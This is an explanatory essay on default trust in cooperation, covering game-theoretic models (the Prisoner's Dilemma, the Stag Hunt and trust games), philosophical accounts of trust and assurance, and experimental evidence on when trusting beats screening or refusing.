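# Default trust in productive cooperation, and how opportunists exploit it

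## Cooperation, surplus and the temptation to cheat

Productive cooperation is any arrangement that leaves the parties with more in total than they would have had apart. Often one party pays, works or hands something over before the other does its share, and is vulnerable in the meantime. Default trust means going ahead without proof that the partner is reliable, and without constant checking, until evidence against them turns up. Opportunists exploit this trust by not doing their share. Economists, philosophers and biologists have mostly studied the problem through a few simple games, and the later arguments are hard to follow without them.

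The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the sale of a used car as an example. The buyer has just paid and the seller has not yet handed over the title. Suppose the car is worth $6,000 to the seller and $10,000 to the buyer, and they agreed on $8,000. If the sale goes through, each is $2,000 better off than without the deal. Their combined gain of $4,000 is the surplus from cooperating. It arises because the car goes to someone who values it more, and the price only determines how the two split it. If the seller keeps both the money and the car, the $8,000 changes hands but creates no surplus.

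In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished buying with ready money from a covenant, in which one side delivers and leaves the other to perform later. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007), a study of trust experiments, starts from the observation that many transactions are neither simultaneous nor cheap to enforce, so one party has to trust and the other has to be trustworthy.

### Two farmers and a day's work

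The philosopher David Hume described two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if each helped with the other's harvest. Neither helps, because neither expects the other to return the help, and in Hume's words, "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security."

Suppose each farmer has one spare day's work, worth 4 units to that farmer and 10 to the neighbour at harvest time. The farmer who must help first is the trustor, the one who makes herself vulnerable. The neighbour, who can then honour or abuse her trust, is the trustee.

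| What happens | Trustor gets | Trustee gets | Total | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustor refuses to deal | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Trustor helps, trustee helps back | 10 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Trustor helps, trustee does not | 0 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

A day's work is worth 10 in the neighbour's field and only 4 at home, so each day's work that goes to the neighbour adds 6. If the trustee honours the trust, two days' work change fields and create a surplus of 12. If the trustee cheats, only one does, and the surplus is 6. The trustee gets all of it, plus the 4 that the trustor loses. Cheating in this example therefore takes from the trustor and also leaves half the possible surplus uncreated.

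Game theorists label these payoffs T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker). T is the payoff for abusing trust (14 here), R the payoff for honoured cooperation (10), P the payoff when nobody cooperates (4) and S the payoff for being cheated (0). "Punishment" is a slightly misleading label, because P is just what the parties have if the deal never happens.

Suppose the two farmers will deal only once, nobody else will hear how it went, and each cares only about their own payoff. Once the trustee's corn is in, he can help the trustor in return and finish with 10, or stay at home and finish with 14, so he stays at home. The trustor can predict this, so she knows she will finish with 0 if she helps and 4 if she refuses. She refuses, and both end up with 4 when they could have had 10.

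A promise from the trustee would not change this, because once the help has arrived he still gets 14 by cheating and only 10 by keeping his word. This can happen without anyone being spiteful or confused. The trustee loses as much as the trustor does. Being free to cheat leaves him 6 worse off, and he would gladly give up that freedom beforehand if he had a believable way to do so.

### Three games

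The best-known game in this family is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story, a prosecutor separates two suspects and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing, whatever the other does. Each can cooperate with the other suspect by staying silent, or defect by confessing. To defect is to gain for oneself at the expense of the joint result. The game below uses the farmers' payoffs, but both players now choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

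| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| **Defect** | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 14 instead of 10. If the other defects, it yields 4 instead of 0. Defection is better either way (it "dominates"), so two selfish players both defect and get 4 each. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give the same result. The Prisoner's Dilemma isolates temptation, because even a player who is completely sure of the other's good faith does better by cheating.

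The Stag Hunt removes the temptation and is still difficult. It comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at their post, while any of them could go off and catch a hare alone. The philosopher Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, used these payoffs:

| Stag Hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

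Here R is larger than T, so neither hunter wants to desert a partner who will stay, but each may doubt that the other will. Hunting hare guarantees 3, while hunting stag yields 4 if both hunters do it and nothing otherwise. A hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either expects only 2 from stag, and hunting it makes sense only if the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. Both would prefer the stag, but each fears the other will play it safe, so as Skyrms remarks, "they need a measure of trust" to go after it.

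A hunt that needs everyone to turn up is more likely to fail as the number of hunters grows. If a hunter needs ten others, and each independently has a 90% chance of turning up, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. Hume similarly observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, but a thousand people can hardly manage it.

The third game is the trust game, and the farmers have already played it. With the trustor's choice first, it looks like this:

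| Trust game | Trustee honours | Trustee abuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| **Refuse** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

In this game, the trustor alone risks being cheated, and her partner is the only one tempted to cheat. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as effectively a one-sided Prisoner's Dilemma. A trustor who felt certain of her partner would want to trust him, since she would get 10 instead of 4. She refuses to protect herself, whereas a player in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma may defect out of greed, and the two can look the same to an observer.

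The two games also differ when the players move in turn. If one hunter in the Stag Hunt visibly commits to the stag first, the problem disappears, because the second hunter's best reply is to join in. Cooperating first doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the second player's best reply is to defect. Hume's farmers are in exactly this position.

Experimenters usually play the trust game with money and call it the investment game. Under the rules in EconPort's *Investment Game*, an entry in an online handbook of experimental economics, two strangers start with $10 each. The first may send any part of it to the second, the experimenter triples whatever goes across, and the second may then send some back. Sending A dollars therefore creates a surplus of 2A. If the first player sends all $10, the second holds $40, and any return between $10 and $30 leaves both at least as well off as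 when they began. Backward reasoning gives the same bleak answer as before: a selfish second player returns nothing, so a selfish first player sends nothing. (In the original 1995 experiment, which EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* summarises, 30 of the 32 first movers sent something anyway.)

In the investment game, the total is fixed once the trustor has sent the money, so a trustee who keeps all of it only changes who has it. The same is true of the version in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents behave in games like these. There, as with the farmers, both players get 10 if trust is honoured, but a trustee who abuses it gets 20. In such games, cheating wastes surplus only later, if trustors stop sending money, whereas with the farmers some of the waste is immediate.

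### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stag Hunt has two in which neither player randomizes, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and the first is better for everyone. In the trust game, "trust and honour" is not an equilibrium because the trustee can gain 4 by switching, and the trustor refuses in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and when a game has several, the definition doesn't specify which one to choose.

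Games with several steps often need a stricter version, the subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires each player's plan to be the best at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. This rules out plans that depend on a bluff, such as a threat the player would not want to carry out when the time came.

### Playing more than once

Most real partners expect to meet again, so cheating today can hurt the cheater later. In theory, how much this deters cheating depends on whether the players know when their dealings will end. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten rounds. Selfish players will defect in the tenth because there are no later rounds in which they could be punished. Since they will defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and so on back to the first. The same argument applies if they know only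 the maximum number of rounds.

Real people mostly don't play like this. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. Nash commented that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds. Later theorists showed that cooperation need not depend on poor reasoning. If one player thinks there is some chance that the other is a reciprocator (playing "tit-for-tat", say, which copies the partner's last move), both can have good reason to cooperate until near the end. A purely selfish player gains from being mistaken for a reciprocator, and defects when the end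 is close.

Models of open-ended relationships usually use a continuation probability, w, which is the chance that another round will follow the current one. Players therefore never know that a round is the last. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), which is 2.5 when w is 0.6 and 5 when w is 0.8. The same mathematics applies to players who are sure to meet again but value later payoffs less than present ones.

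Skyrms works through a small case. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, set w at 0.6, and allow only two strategies. Always Defect needs no explanation. Trigger cooperates until the partner defects and never cooperates again. Two Trigger players earn 3 a round for an expected 2.5 rounds, or 7.5. A defector who meets a Trigger player gets 4 once and then 2 a round, for a total of 7. Filling in the other cells the same way gives:

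| Repeated game, w = 0.6 | Other plays Trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 7 |
| **Always Defect** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Repetition has removed the temptation to cheat a cooperative partner, since cheating now yields 7 and cooperating yields 7.5. But cooperating with a cheat still yields less than cheating (4 against 5), so a player still needs some reason to expect that the partner is not an unconditional defector. With these payoffs, the game becomes a Stag Hunt only if w is above one half; in shorter relationships it is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

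### Populations that copy success

All of this reasoning assumes that players calculate, but evolutionary models don't need that assumption. In these models, each member of a population follows a fixed strategy, and members play one another and accumulate payoffs. Members then tend to copy strategies that have earned more than their own, so strategies with higher payoffs spread. Biologists can interpret the copying as reproduction, but for people or firms it is closer to imitation.

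Perret and colleagues use a common version of the rule. A member with payoff f₁ compares itself with another whose payoff is f₂, and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))). β sets how much payoffs matter. When β is zero, the member copies half the time regardless of payoffs, and when β is high, it nearly always copies a member who is doing better. Members also occasionally try a strategy at random, which can introduce new strategies or bring back lost ones. The result is usually the share of time each strategy is in the majority.

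How well a strategy does depends on what the rest of the population does. A trustee who abuses trust earns 14 only while there are trustors left to abuse. In the Stag Hunt, if a share x of the population hunts stag and members meet at random, stag hunters earn 4x on average and hare hunters earn 3. Stag hunting therefore spreads only if more than three quarters of the population already does it. Below that share it dies out, even though everyone would be better off if everyone hunted stag. Skyrms reports that populations with a little random experimentation still spend almost all their time hunting hare.

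In a model by Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle, letting members learn whom to deal with did help. Members returned more often to partners with whom they had done well, and stag hunters found each other. As long as members changed partners faster than they changed strategies, the stag hunters prospered and the hare hunters gradually copied them.

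## What default trust is, and what it is not

A trustor may agree to deal because she thinks well of her partner, because she thinks the odds are good, or because she helps everybody. In the games above, these motives all lead to the same choice. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about which of them count as trust. Default trust avoids part of that disagreement because it describes how someone treats a partner she knows little about, whatever she feels about him.

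A trustor extends default trust when four conditions hold:

- She could refuse to deal.
- By going ahead, she gives the partner the chance to leave her worse off than if she had refused.
- She does not first ask for proof that this partner is reliable, and she neither checks everything he does nor protects herself fully against him.
- She would stop if evidence against him turned up.

A farmer who helps a new neighbour with his corn, without asking around about him first, meets all four conditions as long as she would refuse next year if he never helped with hers. In *The Problem of Trust*, the philosopher Faulkner (2017) gives everyday examples of trust, such as shaking hands on a deal, or not getting a second quote when a mechanic says the car needs a lot of work. He borrows the social theorist Jon Elster's description of trust as lowering one's guard and not taking precautions, even though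 the other person could act in a way that would justify them. Elster's definition is one of the closest in the literature to default trust.

The third condition is a matter of degree. Default trust allows an occasional check, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes, beyond some point more monitoring means less trust. Trust is also usually limited to certain matters. People trust a mechanic with their car but would not think of asking him to deliver their mail.

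A default is what the trustor does before she has evidence either way. In *Trust and Distrust*, the philosopher D'Cruz explains that a person can withhold both trust and distrust from someone and wait and see. Faulkner partly disagrees, because he thinks that where trust is the background attitude, losing it leaves distrust. D'Cruz replies that this describes what happens when trust breaks down, and that people often have no view of someone they have just met. D'Cruz seems right about strangers, but a trustor with no view still has to choose whether to deal with them, and her default determines that choice.

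Default trust is different from believing that someone is trustworthy. A shopkeeper who is sure that her cashier is honest may still count the till every night because her insurer requires it, and in that case she is not extending default trust. A farmer can extend default trust by helping a new neighbour even if she thinks the odds of the neighbour returning the help are no better than even.

Default trust is different from gullibility, which is a failure to notice or act on evidence. *The Value of Trust* (Simpson, 2023) cites research in which people who said in a survey that most people can be trusted were better than others at detecting lies. This correlation doesn't show that trusting makes people more perceptive, but it is evidence against the idea that people who trust readily are easy to fool. The paper also cites a study in which too much trust lowered people's income.

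Hope also differs from default trust, because someone can hope that a partner will behave well and still refuse to deal with him. Philosophers do describe a "therapeutic trust" that rests largely on hope, as when parents leave a teenager in charge of the house, believing that he may well abuse their trust but hoping that being trusted will make him more responsible in time. If he wrecked the house last month, this isn't default trust, because the parents are trusting him despite evidence against him.

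### Trust as a judgement of the odds

The sociologist Diego Gambetta treats trust as a subjective probability, the trustor's own estimate of how likely the other person is to do what she needs. Allegra Lab's *Trust a pragmatics of social life* describes his version of trust as a threshold point on a range of expectations. The trustor cooperates with the other person if her estimate is above the threshold.

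The farmers' payoffs show where a threshold might come from. If the trustor thinks her neighbour will return her help with probability q, her average payoff is 10q from helping him and 4 from refusing, so she should help if q is above 0.4. With other payoffs the threshold is (P − S)/(R − S), which rises as being cheated gets worse. This helps explain why a person might lend a colleague the price of lunch but not her savings, even though her opinion of the colleague is the same.

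On Gambetta's account, someone who extends default trust is using an estimate of how likely partners in general are to cooperate, because she doesn't yet have one for this partner. The main objection is that such an estimate leaves out the partner's motive. A neighbour who is certain to help because he fears the trustor's brothers would be rated above a kind but forgetful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Gambetta's account with other "risk-assessment" views, and reports the criticism that they make no attempt to distinguish trust from mere reliance.

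The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence by whether people see themselves as making a choice. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), he describes familiarity as the background sense of a known world, in which confidence and trust can develop. Confidence is expecting things to go well without considering an alternative, as when people leave the house each morning without a weapon. Trust is choosing to take an avoidable risk, such as buying a used car or leaving a babysitter alone in the apartment. People regret their own decision when their trust turns out to be misplaced, but blame something outside themselves when their confidence does.

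Confidence and trust can turn into each other. According to Luhmann, people who must use a currency have confidence in it, but they need trust to save or invest the money. Default trust counts as trust in this sense, because the trustor could have refused. Habit can make it feel like confidence, though, and Luhmann accepts that trust can become routine. A customer who has used the same garage for ten years may no longer notice that she is taking a risk.

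Luhmann also says that trust is possible only where the potential damage is greater than the advantage sought, since otherwise the decision is ordinary calculation. This looks too strict. Hume's farmer stands to gain 6 if her neighbour keeps faith and to lose 4 if he does not, so by this test her decision to help him would not involve trust. (The condition amounts to requiring a threshold above 50%, and hers is 40%.) Yet she meets Luhmann's other test for trust, the possibility of regret, because she would regret helping a neighbour who then stayed at home.

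### Trust as an expectation about motives

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, but disagree about what else it requires. Russell Hardin's answer is "encapsulated interest", meaning that I trust you if I think you have your own reasons to take my interests into account, usually because you want our relationship to continue. This account is attractive partly because it covers people who know little about each other except their interests. It also fits the repeated games above, in which a partner with enough future dealings to lose does better by cooperating.

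Faulkner objects that Hardin's account doesn't help when two people will deal only once, because they have no relationship to protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different counterexample, in which a sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He wants the relationships to continue and looks after most of the women's interests, so he is trustworthy by Hardin's test, but the women would not consider him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

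Annette Baier considered what people feel when things go wrong and concluded that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. An alarm clock that fails may disappoint its owner, but it can't betray her the way a friend can by promising to wake her and not bothering. Critics reply that people trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

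The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes trust from reliance by the relationship between the two people. For Pettit (2004), treating someone as reliable means acting on a confident belief about how they will behave, for instance that a doctor is competent or a driver careful. Treating them as trustworthy goes further and involves assuming a relationship with them. In later work with Victoria McGeer, he argued that the trustor shows the trustee that she is counting on him and expects him to treat that as a reason for acting. Beyond defining trust, Pettit also thinks that this can give people grounds for trusting strangers.

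On Katherine Hawley's account, trust depends on whether the other person has made a commitment, whatever their motives. In an example of hers that D'Cruz retells, a colleague who misjudges quantities always brings too much lunch, and you plan to eat what she leaves. If she finishes it herself one day, she owes you no apology, because she never committed to feeding you. You relied on her but did not trust her. Hawley's test is easier to apply than Baier's, since commitments are often visible and goodwill usually isn't. It is less useful when the commitment is only implicit, as many are between strangers.

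A trustor who deals with a stranger by default knows very little about his motives. These accounts therefore describe what she might be assuming about him, perhaps without having thought about it. Faulkner thinks the assumption is the basic form of trust. In his view, a trusting person is disposed to presume that others are trustworthy before trusting anyone to do anything in particular. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and describes a basic trust that people need before they can form any justified beliefs. It extends to their own senses and the objects around them. Default trust is much narrower, since the trustor has a partner whom she could refuse and will drop if he cheats.

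Simpson doubts that one definition of trust can cover every case, because people keep stretching the word to fit new situations. To work out who gains and who loses when a partner cheats, we usually need to know only what the trustor put at risk and what would make her stop trusting. Motives matter more when circumstances change and a partner who has always behaved well gets a chance to cheat unpunished.

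### Trust and assurance

Suppose the village fines a farmer 5 units if he accepts help and doesn't return it. Cheating now leaves the trustee with 9 units instead of 14, while keeping his word still leaves him with 10. The trustor can help a neighbour she considers dishonest, because she expects him to act in his own interest. This is assurance, an expectation of cooperation that rests on the partner's incentives. Trust, as distinct from assurance, rests on his character or intentions.

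The distinction comes from the social psychologists Toshio and Midori Yamagishi, who used it in 1994 to explain why their American respondents expressed more trust in people in general than their Japanese respondents did. They proposed that stable, long-lasting relationships in Japan gave people assurance about their partners, so they had less need to trust strangers.

By this standard, much of what Hardin calls trust is assurance, since his trustee behaves well in order to keep a valuable relationship. The political scientist Farrell, in *The Political Economy of Trust*, raises the related worry that if the incentives institutions create explain everything people do, the concept of trust adds nothing to the explanation. What happens when the incentives disappear matters more than the choice of words. The scoundrel and the honest neighbour both turn up to help while the fine is in force,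 but only the honest neighbour would still come if the village abolished it.

In practice, people often rely on both default trust and safeguards. A buyer may know little about a seller but know that she could recover some of her money in court if he cheated. She then relies on default trust only for the part she couldn't recover. If the safeguards leave her nothing to lose, she doesn't need to trust the seller.

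Organisations produce much of this mixed kind of trust. *Creating more trusting and trustworthy organizations* (Kramer, Harris and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "presumptive trust" for trust that people take for granted, and traces it to expectations about shared identity, roles, rules and leaders. A nurse may hand a patient over to an anaesthetist she has never met because both belong to the same hospital, because anaesthetists have to qualify, because the hospital has procedures, and because its managers seem to take them seriously. She relies on her knowledge of the system that put him there, since she knows almost nothing about him. Expectations about rules are close to assurance if somebody enforces the rules, while expectations about identity are closer to trust.

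Kramer and colleagues think trust works best when it has become almost tacit. They also warn that too much presumptive trust is risky where mistakes have serious consequences, and that it can make abuse easier when the people being trusted are not trustworthy.

### Separating trust from cooperation

Researchers who use these games often measure trust by counting cooperative moves. Perret and colleagues object that this confuses cooperation with trust, which is one of its causes. If trusting simply means cooperating, the claim that trust increases cooperation is true by definition and no experiment could test it.

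Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues (2005), in *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*, had made a similar complaint about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting out of fear looks the same as defecting out of greed, so a player may retaliate against a partner who was only protecting herself. This distinction matters because a 1977 review of more than a thousand Prisoner's Dilemma studies concluded that lack of trust prevented cooperation more than greed did. Cooperative moves are just as ambiguous. When players move in turn, the first may cooperate because she expects her partner to reciprocate, or because she is an altruist who would cooperate whatever he did.

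Yamagishi and colleagues defined an act of trust as voluntarily exposing oneself to more good or harm from another person's actions. They defined cooperation as helping someone who gains more from the help than the helper loses by giving it. Asking a stranger at the theatre to watch your coat is an act of trust, and the stranger cooperates by not walking off with it.

They then built a game in which players made the two choices separately. In one version, both players began with payoffs of T = 30, R = 10, P = −10 and S = −30. Before each later round, a player could raise or lower her own stakes by a tenth of the starting values. After one increase, she would gain 11 from mutual cooperation and lose 33 if her partner cheated her. She then chose whether to cooperate or defect, and her partner saw that choice but not her stakes. A player who was unsure of her partner could therefore show good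 faith by cooperating while keeping her stakes low.

Across six studies of such games, cooperation was very high, sometimes about 95%, and higher than in similar Prisoner's Dilemmas without the extra choice. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that cooperation leads to trust, not the reverse. This conclusion fits partners who meet repeatedly and can raise their stakes in small steps. It less clearly applies to default trust, where someone may have to risk a full day's work on a neighbour who has done nothing yet.

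Perret and colleagues instead define trusting a partner as monitoring him less. Their trusting player begins by checking every move. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber his defections by a set margin, she checks only occasionally. If a later check reveals a defection, she goes back to checking every move. They measure trust in a population by the share of members who play strategies like this, which respond to the partner's behaviour but reduce monitoring.

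An observer can apply this definition without knowing what anyone thinks or feels. Perret and colleagues see that as an advantage with AI agents built on language models, whose internal states are hard to interpret. The advantage applies equally to people. The definition also works outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters may cooperate equally well whether or not they keep checking on each other, but they count as trusting only if they have stopped checking.

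The definition leaves out motive and largely leaves out vulnerability, though other writers consider both central. A player who stops checking because she believes her partner is kind counts the same as one who stops because she thinks her partner is too frightened to cheat. People also stop checking when they have insurance or when the sums are too small to bother with, and neither shows much trust. In a one-time deal with no way to undo it or complain, checking afterwards changes nothing, so an observer can infer very little from a player's failure to check.

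This kind of trust also differs from default trust. The player in their model cooperates in the first round, before she has any evidence, but she checks what she gets. Later, when her partner has a record, she mostly stops checking. Default trust, as defined here, means going ahead without proof and without constant checking at the same time. Yamagishi and colleagues would probably say that the player already trusts in the first round, because she has exposed herself to harm. Perret and colleagues count only what comes later as trust.

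### Some hard cases

Pettit gives the example of a motorist who doesn't know the way to the town centre and follows a bus there. She relies on the bus driver, and on a pure probability account of trust she also trusts him, since she is confident that he will go there. But he doesn't know she is behind him, so he hasn't cheated her if he turns off to the depot, and he has nothing to gain by misleading her. Hardin, Baier and Pettit would all call this only reliance. It isn't default trust either, because the driver never has her trust to honour or abuse. Suppose instead that she gets out at a red light, tells him she is lost and asks if she can follow him, and he nods. If he then leads her to the depot for fun, she would be right to feel let down.

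A buyer who pays through escrow gives her money to a third party, who passes it to the seller only when the goods arrive. If the escrow works perfectly, being cheated leaves her no worse off than refusing to deal. In the farmers' game, this would raise S from 0 to 4 and lower the threshold for dealing from 40% to zero. She could then buy from someone she thinks is probably a crook, so her willingness to deal isn't evidence that she trusts him. She still has to trust the escrow agent, and she is partly exposed to the seller if the goods could have a fault she won't notice until he has been paid.

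An employer who watches a worker all day may rightly believe that he is honest, but she is relying on the watching. Perret and colleagues would count this as an absence of trust, and it is also one under the definition of default trust. Watching also makes it harder for her to learn whether he is trustworthy, because a year of good behaviour under a camera is weak evidence of how he will behave without one. D'Cruz points out that a record of reliability loses its value as evidence of trustworthiness if the person turns out to have had no feasible alternative.

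Someone who always cooperates never checks on her partners, so a simple count of checks would rank her as the most trusting player. Perret and colleagues exclude her because their measure covers only players who respond to what their partners do. She fails the fourth condition of default trust for the same reason. She and someone who extends default trust act identically as long as every partner behaves well, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by seeing what each does after being cheated. Perret and colleagues avoid this problem because they write the strategies themselves.

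Software can be on either side of a deal. A purchasing program that pays every invoice is an unconditional cooperator. A program extends default trust, at least on behalf of its owner, if it pays new suppliers without demanding references, checks a few deliveries and cuts off any supplier who cheats. It doesn't need to feel anything to do this, and Baier would not call it trust.

Whether software can be trustworthy depends on what trustworthiness requires. If it means being disposed to honour trust even when abusing it would benefit the trustee, a program with a fixed rule to cooperate qualifies. If it requires goodwill, or being moved by someone's reliance on you, the program is reliable, like an alarm clock, but not trustworthy. In both cases, the trustor also depends on whoever can change the rule.

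## Why productive cooperation is said to need default trust

The philosopher Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, begins with the statement that any collective enterprise requires trust. Others make similar claims about whole societies. In ASU News' *Study shows that trust drives successful market economies* (2025), the researcher Anderies describes a loop in which a loss of trust weakens government and collective action, the economy then does worse, and trust falls further. Such claims don't explain why anyone should extend trust by default, before knowing whether a partner deserves it. The argument for doing so has four premises:

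1. Much of the surplus from cooperation arises only if somebody makes themselves vulnerable first.
2. Contracts and checks cannot remove all of that vulnerability.
3. When most possible partners are honest, screening every one of them costs more than it saves.
4. People who refuse to trust never get the evidence that would correct their distrust.

If all four are true, people who want the surplus should deal with partners who have no record, and stop when evidence turns up against them. Those who insist on proof first will spend too much on screening or turn down good deals, and may never learn what they are missing.

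### Vulnerability and surplus

One of Hume's farmers has to help the other first, because their corn ripens on different days. Many other deals can be arranged to need less trust. A buyer can pay cash on delivery, and a homeowner can pay a builder in ten instalments so that neither has much at risk at any moment. Balliet and Van Lange also concluded from a meta-analysis that trust matters for cooperation mainly when the parties' interests conflict.

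When one side has to go first, the other side may get the whole surplus. In the original investment game of 1995, complete anonymity ruled out reputation and punishment, and the players could not make contracts. According to EconPort, the 32 trustors sent an average of $5.16 of their $10. The experimenters tripled it, so the average pair created a surplus of $10.32. On average, trustees kept all of that and a little more, since trustors got back about 50 cents less than they had sent. Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent.

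Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that trustors also lost money in many later studies, so people who saw trust purely as an investment would keep making bad investments. In the two phone-based experiments in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, trustors got back about 60% and 47% of what they had sent.

Trustors appear to do better in larger samples. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants in total. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on average in that work, trustors sent 50% of their money and trustees returned 37% of the money available to them. If the money sent triples, a trustor needs a third of the tripled amount back to break even, so 37% would give her about $1.11 for every dollar sent.

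Kovacs and colleagues also ran the game themselves, with 7,236 people in samples representative of six rich countries. Trustors sent 60% on average, and trustees returned 34% of everything they held, including their own starting money. A trustor who sends everything breaks even if the trustee returns 25% of that total.

In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, Johnson and Mislin found that the average amount sent ranged from 31% to 76% across studies. Differences in how experimenters ran the game explained about 40% of this variation.

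Some of the money trustors send may not reflect trust. Kovacs and colleagues found that the best predictor of how much a trustor sent was how much the same person gave away in a dictator game, where the recipient can't give anything back. Earlier, smaller studies had found no such link, but this sample is much larger and more representative of the general population.

The premise about vulnerability therefore holds for many deals, but not all. It gives the group a better reason to want trust than it gives the person who trusts. A farmer who helps a cheat still adds to the group's total, but she is worse off herself.

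### What contracts and checks leave over

A contract between the two farmers would have to specify how hard each must work, what happens if it rains, and who decides when the corn is ripe. Drafting it could easily cost more than the 6 units the trustor hopes to gain, and a court could hardly tell whether the neighbour had worked slowly on purpose. Johnson and Mislin note that most contracts are incomplete. For reasons like these, the economist Kenneth Arrow thought that nearly every commercial transaction contains some element of trust.

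A contract can reduce the trust needed even if it doesn't cover the whole loss. If a contract would let the trustor recover 3 of the 4 units she loses when her neighbour cheats, S rises from 0 to 3, and the threshold for dealing falls from 40% to 1/7, or about 14%.

Evidence from different countries fits the idea that safeguards and trust support each other. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, combined five international datasets and found that people trust strangers more in countries with effective, honest institutions (average correlation 0.37). They also cite an experiment in which people were more trusting in a trust game just after experiencing institutions that deterred corruption, which suggests that good institutions cause some of the trust.

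### Trust, screen or refuse

The case against screening depends on h, the share of possible partners who would honour trust. Suppose the trustor knows h but can't tell which neighbours are honest. She has three options:

- **Refuse.** She gets P, which is 4.
- **Trust.** She gets R with probability h and S otherwise, which averages 10h.
- **Screen.** She pays c to find out beforehand what her neighbour is like, then deals with him if he is honest and refuses if he isn't. This averages hR + (1 − h)P − c, or 4 + 6h − c.

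As before, trusting beats refusing when h exceeds (P − S)/(R − S), which is 0.4 here. According to *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, Snijders and Keren proposed this ratio in 1999 as an index of how risky trusting is.

Screening improves on plain trust only when the neighbour turns out to be a cheat. The chance of that is 1 − h, and it saves her P − S, the difference between refusing and being cheated. Screening is therefore better than trusting only if c is below (1 − h)(P − S). It is better than refusing only if c is below h(R − P), because a check that leads to a refusal gains her nothing. If a check costs 1 unit, her average payoffs are:

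| Share of honest partners (h) | Refuse | Trust | Screen (c = 1) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 | Refuse |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 4.8 | Screen |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 6.0 | Screen |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 7.8 | Trust |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 8.4 | Trust |

She should trust if h is above 0.75, screen if it is between 1/6 and 0.75, and refuse if it is below 1/6. Screening can therefore be worthwhile even when most neighbours are honest. At h = 0.6, for example, screening earns her 6.6 and trusting earns 6. If a check takes more than 2.4 units, however, screening is never the best choice, and she should trust whenever h is above 0.4.

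If the check catches only half the cheats, screening is best only when h lies between 0.375 and 0.5. The stakes have a larger effect than the check's accuracy. If all the farmers' payoffs are multiplied by 100 and a perfect check still costs 1, the trustor should skip the check only if more than 99.75% of her neighbours are honest. This is roughly why people buy sandwiches from strangers without checking but pay for a survey before they buy a house.

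Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer give estimates of h in *Trust versus Rationality*. In two of their studies, participants could keep $5 or give it to an anonymous partner, in which case it became $20. The partner could return $10 or keep everything. In the first study 79% of partners returned the $10, and in the second 90% did. With these payoffs, screening a partner would have been worthwhile only if it cost less than $1.05 in the first study and 50 cents in the second.

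That is good evidence for the premise about screening, at least in a laboratory with small sums. The 1995 experiment is less encouraging, since 12 of its 28 trustees returned almost nothing. Dunning and colleagues also report that people honour trust less often when the decision is completely private.

Their participants did not know how honest their partners were. On average they guessed that 45% of partners would return the money in the first study and 59% in the second, and said they would want a 62% or 75% chance of winning before gambling the same $5 on a lottery. In the first study 64% trusted their partner, and in the second 56% did, although only 30% should have, given their guesses and the odds they wanted.

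Dunning and colleagues think that people trust largely because they feel they ought to, since refusing would imply that the other person is dishonest. In one test, some participants learned that their partner would have to flip a coin instead of choosing, so refusing would no longer imply that the partner was dishonest. Their odds improved slightly, but the share who handed over their money fell from 67% to 44%.

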